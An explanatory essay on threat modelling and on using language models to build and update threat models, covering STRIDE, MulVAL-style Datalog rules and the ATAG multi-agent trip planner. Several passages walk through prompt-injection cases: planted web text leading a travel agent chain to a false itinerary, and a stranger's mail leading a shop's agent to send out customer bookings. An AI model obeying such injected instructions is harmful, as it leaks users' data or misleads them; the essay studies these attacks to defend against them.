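# Using language models to build and update threat models, and how reliable the results are

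## What a threat model contains and why it goes out of date

Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, how someone could attack it and what to do about that. The written result, the threat model, is a structured record of the system's parts, the data that moves between them, its defences, its possible attackers and the attacks open to them. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) describes it as "the primary engineering record of the security analysis" of a design. In their account, it can be a report, an operations guide or the rules of a bug bounty, a scheme under which a company pays outsiders for finding flaws. Engineers have practised structured threat modelling for over 25 years, mostly by hand and in meetings. Language models can now read the documents and code that people bring to those meetings, so teams may want to have them build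 the threat model and redo it whenever the system changes.

### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, organised threat modeling around four questions: "What are we working on?", "What can go wrong?", "What are we going to ..." and, once the work is finished, "Did we do a good job?" The wording took from 2006 to 2014 to settle, and *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the choices. "Working on" keeps a team to the part it is changing now, whereas a team asked what it is "building" might reopen the whole product. "Do about it" is wider than "fix" because a team may also drop the risky feature, accept the risk or pass it to someone else. "A good job" covers both whether the analysis was effective and whether it was worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen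 practitioners, uses "good enough" instead of "good" under the heading *What is threat modeling?* Shostack accepts that this helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long term.

### One small web application

To answer the first question, an analyst usually draws a data flow diagram (DFD). *Threat modeling at run time* (Van Landuyt, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) lists its five kinds of element as processes, data stores, external entities, data flows and trust boundaries. For an imaginary bicycle repair shop whose customers book and pay on its website, the diagram has one process (the web application), one data store (the bookings database) and two external entities (the customer's browser and a payment company). Six arrows show the data flows between them. The browser sends bookings to the application and receives pages from it. The application writes to the database and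 reads from it. The application also asks the payment company to charge the customer, and the payment company sends back a message that the customer has paid.

A trust boundary is a line marking where a system should check data or requests before trusting them. The shop needs one between the browser and the application, since anyone on the internet can send the application anything, and another between the application and the payment company. Van Landuyt and colleagues point out that analysts use the same line for the edge of an organisation, a physical wall, a security control or a group of components, and rely on human readers to work out which is meant. If a hosting company runs the shop's server, a box around that server could mean "our machines" or "our staff", and the two readings lead to different threats.

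The usual aid for the second question is STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999.

| Kind of threat | What the attacker does | At the repair shop | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | Sends a forged "paid" message in the payment company's name | Check a digital signature on the message |
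| Tampering | Alters data | Edits the price in the booking form before sending it | Calculate the price on the server |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Claims never to have made a booking | Keep a log of bookings |
| Information disclosure | Reads data meant for others | Changes the booking number in the web address and sees a stranger's details | Check who owns each booking |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable | Fills every repair slot with fake bookings | Limit bookings per account |
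| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights they should not have | Opens the staff page for refunds | Check staff rights on every request |

The defences in the last column answer the third question. Checking each of the six arrows for all six kinds of threat means answering 36 questions, most of them with uninteresting answers, and a real system has far more than six arrows. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. One complained that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of flows. Strictly, it grows in proportion to the number of flows, though that number can rise with the square of the number of parts. STRIDE is still the default. In a community survey that drew on more than 60 organisations, 88% of respondents named it as part of their company's approach,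 according to the Shostack + Friends Blog's *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*.

### What a threat model is not

People often confuse a threat model with three other security documents. One is a vulnerability scan, the output of a program that compares a system with a list of known flaws. A scan might show that the repair shop's login library is two versions old, but it will rarely show that the whole design depends on trusting any message sent in the payment company's name. Kohnfelder and Shostack doubt that anyone can derive a complete threat model even from the full source code, because the code does not record operating procedures or some design choices.

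A penetration test is an attack on the running system by someone the owner has hired. It proves that particular attacks work at the time of the test and within its budget. Shostack's introductory page *Threat Modeling* recommends starting from the architecture instead, so that a team focuses on the systems that matter most rather than just reacting to the "random" issues a test finds. The Dutch practitioners used threat models to plan penetration tests, and used the tests to check whether developers had built the defences they had promised.

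A risk register is a management document that lists things that could hurt the organisation, such as "Leak of customer data", with an owner and a rough size for each. The threat model shows how that leak would happen and which arrow on the diagram it would go through. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, argue that a threat modelling process has to feed into this kind of corporate risk management to have any real effect.

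### Correct, complete, current

A threat model is correct if what it records is true, complete if it records everything that is both true and relevant to an attack, and current if what it records is true now, not only when it was written. A statement that was true when written but is now false is a stale fact. For example, if the shop's threat model says "the application checks the signature on every payment message", that statement becomes stale if the application later stops checking some of them.

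A threat model can have some of these properties and lack others. A one-line model can be correct and current but nearly useless because it leaves so much out. Deleting every doubtful entry improves correctness but makes the model less complete. The properties also differ in how hard they are to check. A reviewer can check correctness by testing each entry, and currency by repeating those tests later. Completeness is harder to check because the reviewer has to look for what the model omits, and there is no master list to compare it with.

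Van Landuyt and colleagues write that an analysis based on a poor system model can miss real threats or report unrealistic ones. Which happens depends largely on what kind of entry is wrong. Someone wastes an afternoon investigating a wrongly recorded weakness, but if the threat model wrongly records a defence, such as the signature check, the forged payment message drops off the list of threats and nobody looks at it again.

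### How a threat model goes out of date

A threat model most obviously goes out of date when the system changes. If the repair shop adds a feature for uploading photographs of damaged bicycles, the diagram will lack a data flow and a data store, and the model will omit attacks that might be hidden in an image file. Van Landuyt and colleagues give the example of a cargo ship whose owner installs a wireless network for the crew's private use. The original analysis did not cover this subsystem, and no one will find the threats it brings without repeating the analysis.

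A threat model can also go out of date because attackers learn new techniques. For example, someone may publish a way to forge the signatures that the payment company uses. An attack that the analyst had reasonably ruled out is then practical, even though the shop has changed nothing and its diagram is still accurate.

Finally, people begin to use the system differently. The booking form has a box for notes, which the threat model treats as harmless text about squeaking brakes. Customers start to write "key under the flowerpot, door code 4417" in it, and the database then holds information that a burglar could use. *Threat Models over Space and Time* (2023), a case study of messaging apps with end-to-end encryption (which only the sender and recipient can read), gives real examples. Some people use these apps on shared devices, or on devices that someone else manages, so the person holding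 the phone is not always the one the designers had in mind. According to the study, a product that gains millions of users can also outgrow its threat model. A system's surroundings can change too, even if its software does not. On Van Landuyt's ship, attacks through the port's management system matter in harbour but are irrelevant at sea.

The three causes show up in different places. A change to the system normally appears in its source code or configuration, and a new attack often appears in a public advisory. A change in use may appear only in the data people enter and the logs of what they do. An updating process that only rereads the source code after every change will therefore miss the door codes.

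### Continuous threat modelling before language models

Continuous threat modelling means revising the threat model with each relevant change to the system, rather than at fixed dates. The idea is older than the language models that might now do the revising. The Threat Modeling Manifesto lists "continuous refinement over a single delivery" among its values, and Izar Tarandach, who co-wrote it, published a method called continuous threat modelling in 2019. The method's slogan was "Threat model every story", a story being a small unit of planned work in agile software development. Tarandach and Matthew Coles then gave the method a chapter, "Continuous Threat Modeling", in their O'Reilly book on threat modelling. They were writing for teams that alter their systems many times a day, whereas the older methods suited teams that finished a design before they built it.

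Other people tried to move the threat model closer to the code. With pytm, a developer describes the system's elements and flows in a short Python program, which the tool uses to draw the diagram and list threats. With Threatspec, developers write security notes as annotations beside the code they concern, and the tool assembles a system model from them. Both let developers keep the threat model in the same repository as the software, where a reviewer can see the two change together. A person still has to notice that a change matters and edit the description. *Automated Threat Analysis and Management in a Continuous Integration Pipeline* (Sion, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2021) went further by placing the analysis in the automated sequence of builds and tests that code changes pass through.

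In 2021, Van Landuyt and colleagues went further and proposed deriving the system model from the running system. Their "reflective" threat modelling would combine three views: the design structure, from code and data schemas; the deployment, from the configuration files that place software on machines; and the actual interactions, from logs and audit trails. In a later stage, the system would also act on the analysis, for instance by switching to stronger encryption when the ship enters port. This was a research agenda with no working system, and they openly acknowledged the obstacles. The sources come in incompatible forms, constant inspection slows a system down, and nobody had a reliable way to turn thousands of logged events into a diagram with a dozen boxes. Attackers would also have a reason to target a system that can lower its own defences.

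Yskout and colleagues also wanted a way to tell, while a system runs, how closely its threat model still matches reality, but in 2020 they could not say which metrics would measure this.

### Why people stopped updating

The most obvious reason threat models go out of date is that updating them takes so much expert time. Yskout and colleagues examined 20 projects that Toreon, a Belgian firm specialising in threat modelling, carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. The average project took about 69 hours of the experts' time, with a standard deviation of 32, and typically involved around ten people. Only about a third of the effort went on finding threats, and the rest went on agreeing the scope, drawing the system, and checking and presenting the results. When a threat model needed revision, often the only practical option was to repeat the entire process. A team that did this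 for a release every two weeks would spend roughly 1,800 expert hours a year, about one person's full-time job. No sensible team would do that, so without a quick way to revise only the affected part, the realistic alternative is to leave the threat model unchanged.

Verreydt and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who agreed overwhelmingly that threat modelling should be continuous but said that in their organisations it was mostly a one-time activity. Security teams were still working through a backlog of applications already in service. Follow-up depended on developers' goodwill and product managers' priorities. None of the organisations had tools that would trigger a reassessment after a risky change. Participants also had to start each session by correcting the system description because, as one put it, "the documentation we get is almost never up-to-date".

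In *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice*, Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021) interviewed eleven security experts who work on systems such as vehicles and industrial plants. They found that organisations often don't update the threat model when they modify the system. Some participants had no process for revising it, including one who had no part in running the systems afterwards, as is common for consultants. In *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard*, Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) found that almost all of the 25 open-source developers they studied did threat modelling ad hoc. About half mainly reported threats as separate items in an issue tracker, which gives no overall view of them, and only a few kept a structured threat model that they revisited when security-related code changed.

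A larger survey, Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025), reports more encouraging results. It covers 130 respondents in North America, at companies with at least 500 developers. 45% said they do threat modelling for every release, 18% every year and 37% only once per product. In the automotive sector, 72% said once. Security Compass sells threat modelling software, and it recruited people who rated themselves competent in secure coding, so the 45% is probably too high. A team can also threat model a new release without correcting the old entries.

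Teams may also have reasons besides cost to leave a threat model out of date. Verreydt's participants valued the process more than the quality of the document. Yskout and colleagues also count shared understanding among the people in the room as one of the main benefits, and warn against cutting the sessions short. If people mainly want the conversation, they lose little when the document goes out of date, and may see little need for a machine that keeps it current. This argument is weaker where someone later relies on the document, as a penetration tester or a customer might.

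### Why agents make it harder

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions that do things like read mail or run code. Suppose the repair shop gives an agent four tools: read the shop's mail, look up bookings, issue refunds and send mail. A developer wrote every data flow in the old website, so a careful reader of the code could draw them all. With the agent, the model chooses at run time which tools to call, in what order, and what to pass from one to the next.

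A stranger can exploit this through prompt injection, by sending the shop a message with a line telling the agent to look up the last ten bookings and mail them to an outside address. If the agent complies, it makes only calls that it has permission to make, but customer data still flows from the database to the stranger through a sequence of calls that no developer wrote. With four tools there are 12 ways to pass one tool's output to another. With five there are 20, and the number of longer chains grows faster. A threat model limited to chains that somebody has seen will miss those that an attacker has yet to provoke, but a list of every possible chain will include many that never occur.

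An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that AI strains all four questions, since STRIDE assumes software that behaves the same way each time, whereas language models give results that vary between trials and allow only statistical assurances. That seems too hard on STRIDE, which can still classify the theft of the bookings as information disclosure. The problem starts earlier, with "What are we working on?", because the code no longer determines the diagram. Methods for such systems do not always fit either. The practitioners in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) rated one method lower on some counts, perhaps because it focused on attacks against a company's own models, whereas their company rented a language model from a supplier. They asked for checklists and short training sessions.

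The threat model can also go out of date when the supplier replaces the rented language model with a newer version that responds differently to the same mail. The same can happen when someone at the shop rewords the agent's standing instructions, or when the maker of an external tool changes what the tool does. These changes may not appear in the shop's code history, where a developer would normally look for a reason to reopen the threat model.

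## Facts, rules and derived threats

When a supplier replaces the language model behind the repair shop's agent, someone has to find the entries in the threat model that depended on the old model. If the threat model is written as prose, that means rereading all of it. A program can find them if the threat model separates observations about the system from the conclusions that follow from them. Each observation is a fact, one checkable statement such as "this agent can send data to the internet". A rule states in general terms which facts together make an attack step possible. A derived threat follows from applying the rules to the facts, so the program can recompute it whenever a fact changes.

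The scheme is older than today's language models. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) used it to find attacks that cross several machines on an office network. Other researchers have since extended the program to cloud services, containers and, more recently, AI agents.

### How to read the notation

A fact in MulVAL looks like this:

```
hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80).
```

The word before the brackets, called the predicate, names a relation, and the words inside are the things it relates. "hacl" stands for host access control list. The line means that the network lets traffic from the internet reach port 80 of the web server over TCP. Swapping the first two words inside the brackets would mean that the web server can reach the internet. Other predicates record that a machine runs a program with a known flaw, or which user account the program runs under.

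A rule has a conclusion, then the sign ":-", which means "if", and then conditions separated by commas, which mean "and":

```
netAccess(P, H2, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(P, H1, Priv),
    hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port).
```

Words that start with a capital letter are variables and can stand for anything, while words in lower case name particular things. So if an attacker P can run code on machine H1, and the network lets H1 reach machine H2, then P can reach H2 in the same way. A variable must stand for the same thing throughout a rule. H1 appears in both conditions, so the machine where the attacker can run code must be the same one that the network lets reach H2. If two facts use different names for that machine, the rule can't combine them and yields nothing. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) explains that a lone underscore is a wildcard.

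Logicians call this kind of rule a Horn clause. Its general form is L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ, where the single conclusion L₀ is true if all n conditions are true. A fact is a Horn clause with no conditions. A plain Horn clause cannot contain "not", and two ways of reaching the same conclusion need two rules. In Datalog, the language MulVAL uses, rules also cannot introduce new names. If the facts mention k names, a predicate with two arguments can hold for at most k² pairs, so the program always runs out of new conclusions and stops.

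It is simplest to picture the engine as a loop that tries every rule on the facts, adds the conclusions to them, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. MulVAL's engine works backwards from a question and stores each result, but it reaches the same answers. It can also print the rule and the facts behind each conclusion, so a reader can follow an attack step by step.

In one of Ou and colleagues' examples, a web server and a file server each run a program with a flaw that lets an outsider take control. An attacker on the internet can reach only the web server. The engine derives that the attacker can run code on the web server, then (by the rule above) reach the file server, and then take over the file server too. The office workstations run programs stored on the file server, so the attacker can replace one of these programs with a malicious version, wait for an employee to start it,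 and read a confidential project plan on the workstation. None of the rules mention project plans or this particular network. When Ou and colleagues changed the facts to describe a repaired network and ran the engine again, it no longer derived the attack.

They also tried MulVAL on part of a real network with seven hundred users. The scanner found four flaws on the workstations, but the engine derived an attack from only one, in a library for reading images. An attacker needed an account on the machine to use the other three, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. The administrators patched only the library, which avoided the restart that patching the rest would have required.

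MulVAL assumes that an attacker never loses anything by gaining more access, a property that Ou and colleagues call monotonicity. The engine therefore never has to withdraw a conclusion, which helps to make it fast. In 2005, analyzing 2,000 machines took 15.8 seconds on a desktop computer, far less than the nearly four minutes needed to scan a single machine for its facts. The same assumption means that the rules cannot describe an alarm that locks the attacker out halfway through an attack.

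### From one planted sentence to a false itinerary

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, extends MulVAL to systems in which several agents pass work to each other. It keeps MulVAL's engine but uses new predicates and rules. For example, "hacl" now means that one agent passes data directly to another. The first version of the paper covers two applications, and the conference version (Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues, 2026) covers three.

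One application plans trips using three agents, all running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. A city selection agent reads the traveller's request and extracts the destination, dates and interests. A travel research agent looks up hotels, sights and restaurants on the web, and an itinerary agent turns the results into a day-by-day plan.

The attack starts with prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, adds that the text need not be visible to a human. This works because language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

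In Gandhi and colleagues' scenario, a traveller asks for five days of culture in Palermo, and the attacker inserts a sentence telling the planner to prefer a certain blog. The research agent visits the blog, where hidden text recommends a bar as one of the best in Palermo but gives coordinates in the Austrian Alps, about 1,000 kilometres away. The itinerary agent then sends the traveller to the place the attacker chose.

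The threat model for this application has 13 facts. With shorter names, and without the arguments that play no part here, they are:

| Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent(city)` | The city agent receives the user's request |
| `outputAgent(itinerary)` | The itinerary agent gives the user the final answer |
| `hacl(city, research)` | The city agent passes its output to the research agent |
| `hacl(research, itinerary)` | The research agent passes its output to the itinerary agent |
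| `externalInteraction(research, internet)` | The research agent sends requests to the internet |
| `externalInteraction(internet, research)` | The research agent receives data from the internet |
| `llmEngine(city, gpt4oMini)`, and the same for `research` and `itinerary` | Each agent uses GPT-4o-mini (three facts) |
| `vulExists(gpt4oMini, badLink)` | The model can fall for a planted link |
| `vulExists(gpt4oMini, badInteraction)` | The model can be led into dealing with a hostile site |
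| `vulExists(gpt4oMini, badContent)` | The model can accept content that an attacker has crafted |
| `missingGuardrail(city, inputSanitization)` | Nothing filters the request before the city agent reads it |

Gandhi and colleagues' three rules for this attack, shortened in the same way, are:

```
promptInjection(A) :-
    inputAgent(A), llmEngine(A, M), vulExists(M, badLink),
    missingGuardrail(A, inputSanitization).

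excessiveAgency(B) :-
    promptInjection(A), hacl(A, B), llmEngine(B, M),
    vulExists(M, badInteraction), externalInteraction(B, internet).

misinformation(C) :-
    excessiveAgency(B), hacl(B, C), outputAgent(C),
    llmEngine(C, M), vulExists(M, badContent).
```

The engine applies the first rule with A as the city agent and M as GPT-4o-mini. The city agent takes the user's request, it uses GPT-4o-mini, that model is vulnerable to a planted link, and nothing filters the request. All four conditions match facts in the table, so the engine adds `promptInjection(city)` to the list.

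That conclusion satisfies the first condition of the second rule. The city agent passes its output to the research agent, which can contact the internet and uses a model that a hostile site can exploit, so the engine adds `excessiveAgency(research)`. Excessive agency means that an agent does more than its job requires, here by following the attacker's pointer to the blog.

The third rule applies because the research agent passes its output to the itinerary agent, which answers the user and whose model can accept crafted content. The engine then adds `misinformation(itinerary)`, which represents the false itinerary. Each step uses four facts, and the second and third steps also use the previous step's conclusion.

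That accounts for 12 of the 13 facts. The remaining fact is that the research agent receives data from the internet, which is how the hidden text gets in. The second rule checks only that the agent can send requests out, so the engine would derive the same threat for an agent that posts to a website and never reads anything back. The facts also don't include how the attacker got a sentence into somebody else's request. The scenario doesn't explain this either, and because no rule requires it, the output doesn't show that the explanation is missing.

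### False facts and missing facts

Suppose the developers added a filter to the city agent, but the threat model still contains the `missingGuardrail` fact. The engine derives a path that the filter has blocked, or at least made harder, and prints it with the facts it used. A developer who reads the output can recognize the outdated fact and delete it.

Suppose that there is no filter and nobody recorded its absence. The first rule fails, so the second and third fail too, and the engine reports no threats, just as it would for a system with perfect defences. Losing any other fact among the 12 also removes the false itinerary, because the example has only one path to it. But if the lost fact belongs to the second or third rule, the engine still reports the steps before that rule.

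The missing guardrail is the easiest of these facts to forget. Gandhi and colleagues record the absence of a defence as a positive fact because Horn clauses have no "not". Few design documents list missing filters, since people usually document what they have built. An analyst who faithfully copies a document that omits them will produce a threat model in which every agent looks protected.

MulVAL has the safer default in its final check, which reports any access that the security policy does not explicitly allow. Ou and colleagues add "not" to the language for this step alone. If an administrator forgets to list a permitted access, the result is a false alarm, which somebody will notice. ATAG could do the same with the condition `not hasGuardrail(A, inputSanitization)`, so that a forgotten defence adds a path. Ou and colleagues note that the analysis stays efficient with this kind of negation.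 There would be more false alarms, at least until someone had recorded all the existing defences, but that seems worth accepting for a threat model that a machine fills in.

A misspelt name can have the same effect as a missing fact. In the facts printed in the 2025 paper, the middle agent appears as both "travelResearch" and "travelRsrch", and the last agent as both "itineraryGeneration" and "itineraryGen", probably to fit the narrow column. A person can tell that each pair refers to one agent, but the engine treats the four names as four different agents. Given the facts exactly as printed, it could derive the first step but not the next, because the names would not match.

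Even with the names corrected, the printed second rule would fail because it uses the variable `_DataType` both for the data passed between the agents and for the data sent to the internet. In Prolog, the language on which MulVAL runs, only a lone underscore is a wildcard, and a longer name must keep one value throughout the rule. In the facts, the first value is "json" and the second is "text". The paper's graph shows the whole path, so the team presumably ran files that differ from the printed ones. Either mistake would have shortened the list of threats without producing an error message.

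One experiment shows how much missing facts can matter. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, gave MulVAL the results of a vulnerability scan of 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations. Two teams of Swedish defence specialists then attacked the machines for two days. MulVAL had derived a complete takeover for 80 machines, and the attackers took over 6 of them. They also took over 34 of the 119 machines for which MulVAL had derived no complete takeover, each time through a flaw the scanner had not reported.

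When Sommestad and Sandström added the missed flaws by hand, MulVAL predicted only 7 of the 34 takeovers, because it assumed that every remotely exploitable flaw gave an attacker the rights of an ordinary user, never full control. Once they corrected that too, it predicted all 34. The 74 machines that survived despite a predicted takeover are weaker evidence of error, because two days of failed attacks do not prove that an attack is impossible. The networks were also unusually vulnerable, and the simulated users opened every attachment. But these limitations do not easily explain the 34 missed takeovers. Someone reading MulVAL's output could not have found these errors by checking its entries, because none described a complete takeover of those machines.

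The same experiment weakens the claim that readers will catch false facts. MulVAL produced 495,360 attack paths for the eight networks. A reader could in principle spot a false path, but there are too many for anyone to read them all. Readers can check the facts directly instead, because there are far fewer of them.

Ou and colleagues partly address missing facts by testing hypothetical ones. Their program adds a hypothetical flaw to each kind of software in turn and checks whether the security policy still holds. For 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of software, this took 12 seconds for one flaw at a time and 273 seconds for every pair. An analyst could test the trip planner in the same way by assuming that each agent in turn lacks a filter. The method only helps with kinds of facts that someone has thought to vary.

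Rules can also be missing. Suppose the developers put a fourth agent, with no internet access, between the research and itinerary agents to check prices. The false recommendation could pass straight through it. But the third rule applies only when the research agent hands its output directly to the agent that answers the user, and no rule covers contamination passing through an agent in between, so the path disappears even though every fact is correct. MulVAL can follow longer paths because its engine can apply the rule about reaching one machine from another any number of times. Gandhi and colleagues wrote their rules for the attacks in their case studies, so ATAG's success in finding those attacks is weak evidence of how well it would find others.

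A language model can help write more rules, as it did for Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*. They note that a scanner may miss the evidence, the conversion into facts may drop or mislabel it, and the rules may fail to cover an attack. Other rules are too loose and admit logically valid but irrelevant paths.

### Facts and judgements

Severity, likelihood and the attacker's motive are judgements, so they do not fit well into facts and rules. People who disagree about whether the research agent can fetch web pages can check its configuration, but there may be nothing to check if they disagree about whether a false itinerary is a "high" or a "medium" threat. A threat model still needs these judgements because no team can fix everything at once.

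ATAG's predicate for a model's weaknesses has a slot for severity, but the trip planner's facts leave it blank and no rule uses it. To rank the threats, Gandhi and colleagues calculate a separate score by multiplying an agent's number of interactions, as a stand-in for impact, by the attack's success rate in published experiments. In the trip planner, the research agent has two connections to other agents and the itinerary agent has one. The research agent therefore counts as having twice the impact, although the itinerary agent sends the traveller to the wrong place. The team's attack database gives no success rate for one attack that they carried out themselves.

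Another approach is to attach a probability to each fact. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses these to calculate a probability for each derived conclusion. Someone still has to supply the starting probabilities and decide how the facts depend on each other. If each of the trip planner's three steps worked half the time, independently of the others, the whole attack would succeed one time in eight. But all three agents use the same model. If an attack that fools one of them always fools the other two, the whole attack would succeed half the time.

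Motive is even harder, because the derivation is the same whether the attacker wants to rob tourists or fill an unpopular bar. Those two attackers would put in very different amounts of effort, which matters a great deal when a company decides how much to spend on a defence.

Some statements in the table also look more factual than they are. Planted links fool GPT-4o-mini only some of the time, depending on the wording and the task, but `vulExists` records a plain yes. The guardrail fact likewise records only whether a defence is present, so under the first rule a filter that catches half of all injections removes the path as completely as a perfect one would. The NCSC describes existing defences as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it, so the presence of a defence should rarely be taken to mean that the system is safe.

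The yes-or-no treatment causes particular trouble when a supplier replaces the model. ATAG takes its `vulExists` facts from the team's database, which in 2025 held 44 records on 37 versions of language models. If someone correctly updates `llmEngine` to a model released last week, the database will probably have no records on that model. Then no `vulExists` fact matches, and the trip planner appears to have no threats. A sensible tool would treat a model as vulnerable until someone had tested it.

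It seems best to store each judgement next to the derived threat it applies to, with the date and the name of the person who made it. When the facts behind a threat change, the tool can prompt that person to review the judgement. The tool should not recalculate a judgement such as "medium" itself.

### What prose does better

Most threat models are still written in prose, perhaps with a diagram. Some new tools also use prose, including OpenAI's Codex Security, which looks for flaws in code. Anyone on the team can read and write prose, and it can record things for which nobody has defined a predicate. For example, "We don't know how an attacker would get a sentence into the traveller's request" is a useful entry in a threat model, but ATAG's facts cannot express it.

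The prose description of a system can be more accurate than the facts that accompany it. Gandhi and colleagues' other 2025 example is an application that answers email, with a categoriser agent that sorts incoming messages. They explain in the text that every agent uses GPT-4o-mini and that the categoriser lacks sufficient guardrails. The printed facts include neither statement for the categoriser, but they list the drafter agent's missing guardrail twice. The engine could not derive the attack's final step, a leak of private mail, from those facts, although someone who read only the text would have understood it.

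Changes to a threat model are hard to interpret when it is written in prose. Suppose one month the document says "the city agent does not currently validate requests", and the next month it says "requests to the city agent undergo basic checks". A reader has to work out whether the system changed or someone merely reworded the sentence, and which threats depended on it. If the threat model is written as facts, a program can compare the two lists and report that one `missingGuardrail` line is gone, along with three threats derived from it. The reader can then decide whether "basic checks" justify removing them.

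A language model can reread and rewrite a prose threat model after every change, which removes much of the labour. But two runs may word the same threat differently, or one may drop a threat for no reason, and comparing the texts will not distinguish these differences from real changes. An inference engine, by contrast, gives the same output for the same facts and rules.

The structured form takes more work to set up. For *A set of semantic data flow diagrams and its security analysis*, Brazhuk (2023) converted 180 configuration files for container-based applications into diagrams that a program can query. He first had to build a dictionary by hand so that the program could identify "mongo", for example, as a database. He reports that this dictionary strongly influences the analysis. The files also need not list which services depend on each other, so a person had to add the links that the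 program missed.

Facts can also be stored as a graph instead of in Datalog. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026), labelled links record which model an agent uses, which tools it loads and where it sends messages. An audit rule starts at a suspicious point in the graph and follows the links back to a possible origin. ACaM, a tool for checking what agents' tools can do, also builds a graph, in its case of capabilities.

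For a system that changes every few weeks, the parts that change most often are worth keeping as facts. In an agent system, these are the tools, connections, permissions, model versions and defences. The system's purpose, the assumptions about attackers and the reasons for accepting a risk can stay in prose, because they change more slowly and lose a lot of meaning when written as predicates. A team that splits its threat model this way needs a reliable source for the facts, but many of them are recorded only in prose written for another purpose.

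## Proposing facts from documentation

Most teams have plenty of prose about their systems, such as design documents, wiki pages and tickets (short records in which developers request and discuss changes). A language model can read all of it and propose facts for the threat model. Suppose the repair shop's design document has this paragraph about the mail agent:

> The assistant reads incoming mail and answers customers' questions about their bookings. It can refund up to £50. Dana approves anything larger. Customer details stay in the bookings database.

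If someone asks a model for facts about the agent, it might propose these nine:

| Proposed fact | Basis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the shop's mail | Stated | First sentence |
| The agent can issue refunds | Stated | Second sentence |
| Customer details never leave the bookings database | Stated | Last sentence |
| The agent can look up bookings | Inferred | It could hardly answer the questions otherwise |
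| The agent can send mail | Inferred | It answers customers, though it might only write drafts for staff |
| Strangers can send text to the agent | Inferred | Anyone can write to the shop |
| The payment company blocks unapproved refunds above £50 | Supplied | Some systems enforce limits this way, but this one may be just a line in the agent's instructions |
| The bookings database is encrypted | Supplied | Usual in similar systems |
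| The shop keeps a log of refunds | Supplied | Usual in similar systems |

A stated fact appears in the text. An inferred fact follows from the text plus an assumption that the writer would probably accept. A supplied fact comes from the model's general knowledge of similar systems, and nothing in the text supports it.

The threat model has to include inferred facts, marked as inferred. Keeping only the stated facts would lose the attack in which a stranger's message makes the agent mail out ten bookings. That attack needs four facts: the agent reads mail, strangers can write to it, it can look up bookings, and it can send mail. Only the first is in the text. Supplied facts are riskier, since all three in the table are defences and a false defence hides threats. It is best to turn supplied facts into questions for someone at the shop, such as "Is the bookings database encrypted?"

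### Finding facts and inventing threats

Many tools never produce a list like this. STRIDE GPT, an early open-source tool, takes a description of an application and returns threats under the six STRIDE headings. Elsharef and colleagues also proposed using language models for threat modelling at a 2024 workshop of the NDSS security conference. *Auspex* (2025) describes a tool that prompts a model with the system description to get a list of threat scenarios, then uses further prompts to label each one.

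If such a tool misses the theft of the bookings, nobody can tell why. The model may have missed that the agent sends mail, or it may have identified this and still missed the attack. Better documents might fix the first failure but would do little for the second. Studies that score only the final list of threats can't distinguish these failures either. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, found that their tool covered more known vulnerabilities than Microsoft's, but they gave both tools data flow diagrams they had prepared beforehand. Their result therefore doesn't show how well a model would have derived the diagrams from documents.

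### From documents to a list of facts

The tool they tested is ThreMoLIA, which the Blekinge Institute of Technology (BTH) in Sweden is developing with the telecoms company Ericsson for applications that contain a language model. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes four components: data aggregation, retrieval, prompting and quality assurance. The tool produces a threat model with threats and mitigations, but a pipeline that proposes facts needs much the same parts. In 2025 the design was mostly a plan, and the team had only tried giving ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a description of one simple application. The version that Adamov and colleagues tested a year later used GPT-5. According to BTH's project page, *ThreMoLIA*, the project ends in December 2026 and aims to produce a tool ready for Ericsson's own operations.

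The aggregation component collects requirements, design documents, architecture diagrams and threat models from earlier sessions, including those of similar projects. Once the application is running, the component should also take in monitoring data so that the tool can regenerate the threat model when somebody adds a part.

Old threat models are convenient sources because they are already in the right form, but a tool can easily copy a fact about one project into the threat model of another and cite a real document for it. Jedrzejewski and colleagues mention a related danger: language models tend to be biased toward text written by other language models. If a tool reads its own earlier output, a fact it invented could look better supported with every run.

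Diagrams need separate treatment. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a review of work on two other kinds of diagram, covers models that accept images as well as text and recover the structure of a drawing. Misreading one arrowhead reverses a fact, for example by making a database appear to receive data that it sends. If the team still has the file from the drawing program, an ordinary script can usually read the arrows from it exactly, without a model.

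Next, a program splits the documents into passages. A careless split removes context the model needs. If the shop's paragraph breaks after the first sentence, the next passage begins "It can refund up to £50", and the model has to guess what "it" is. Overlapping the passages and attaching the section heading to each one mostly solves this.

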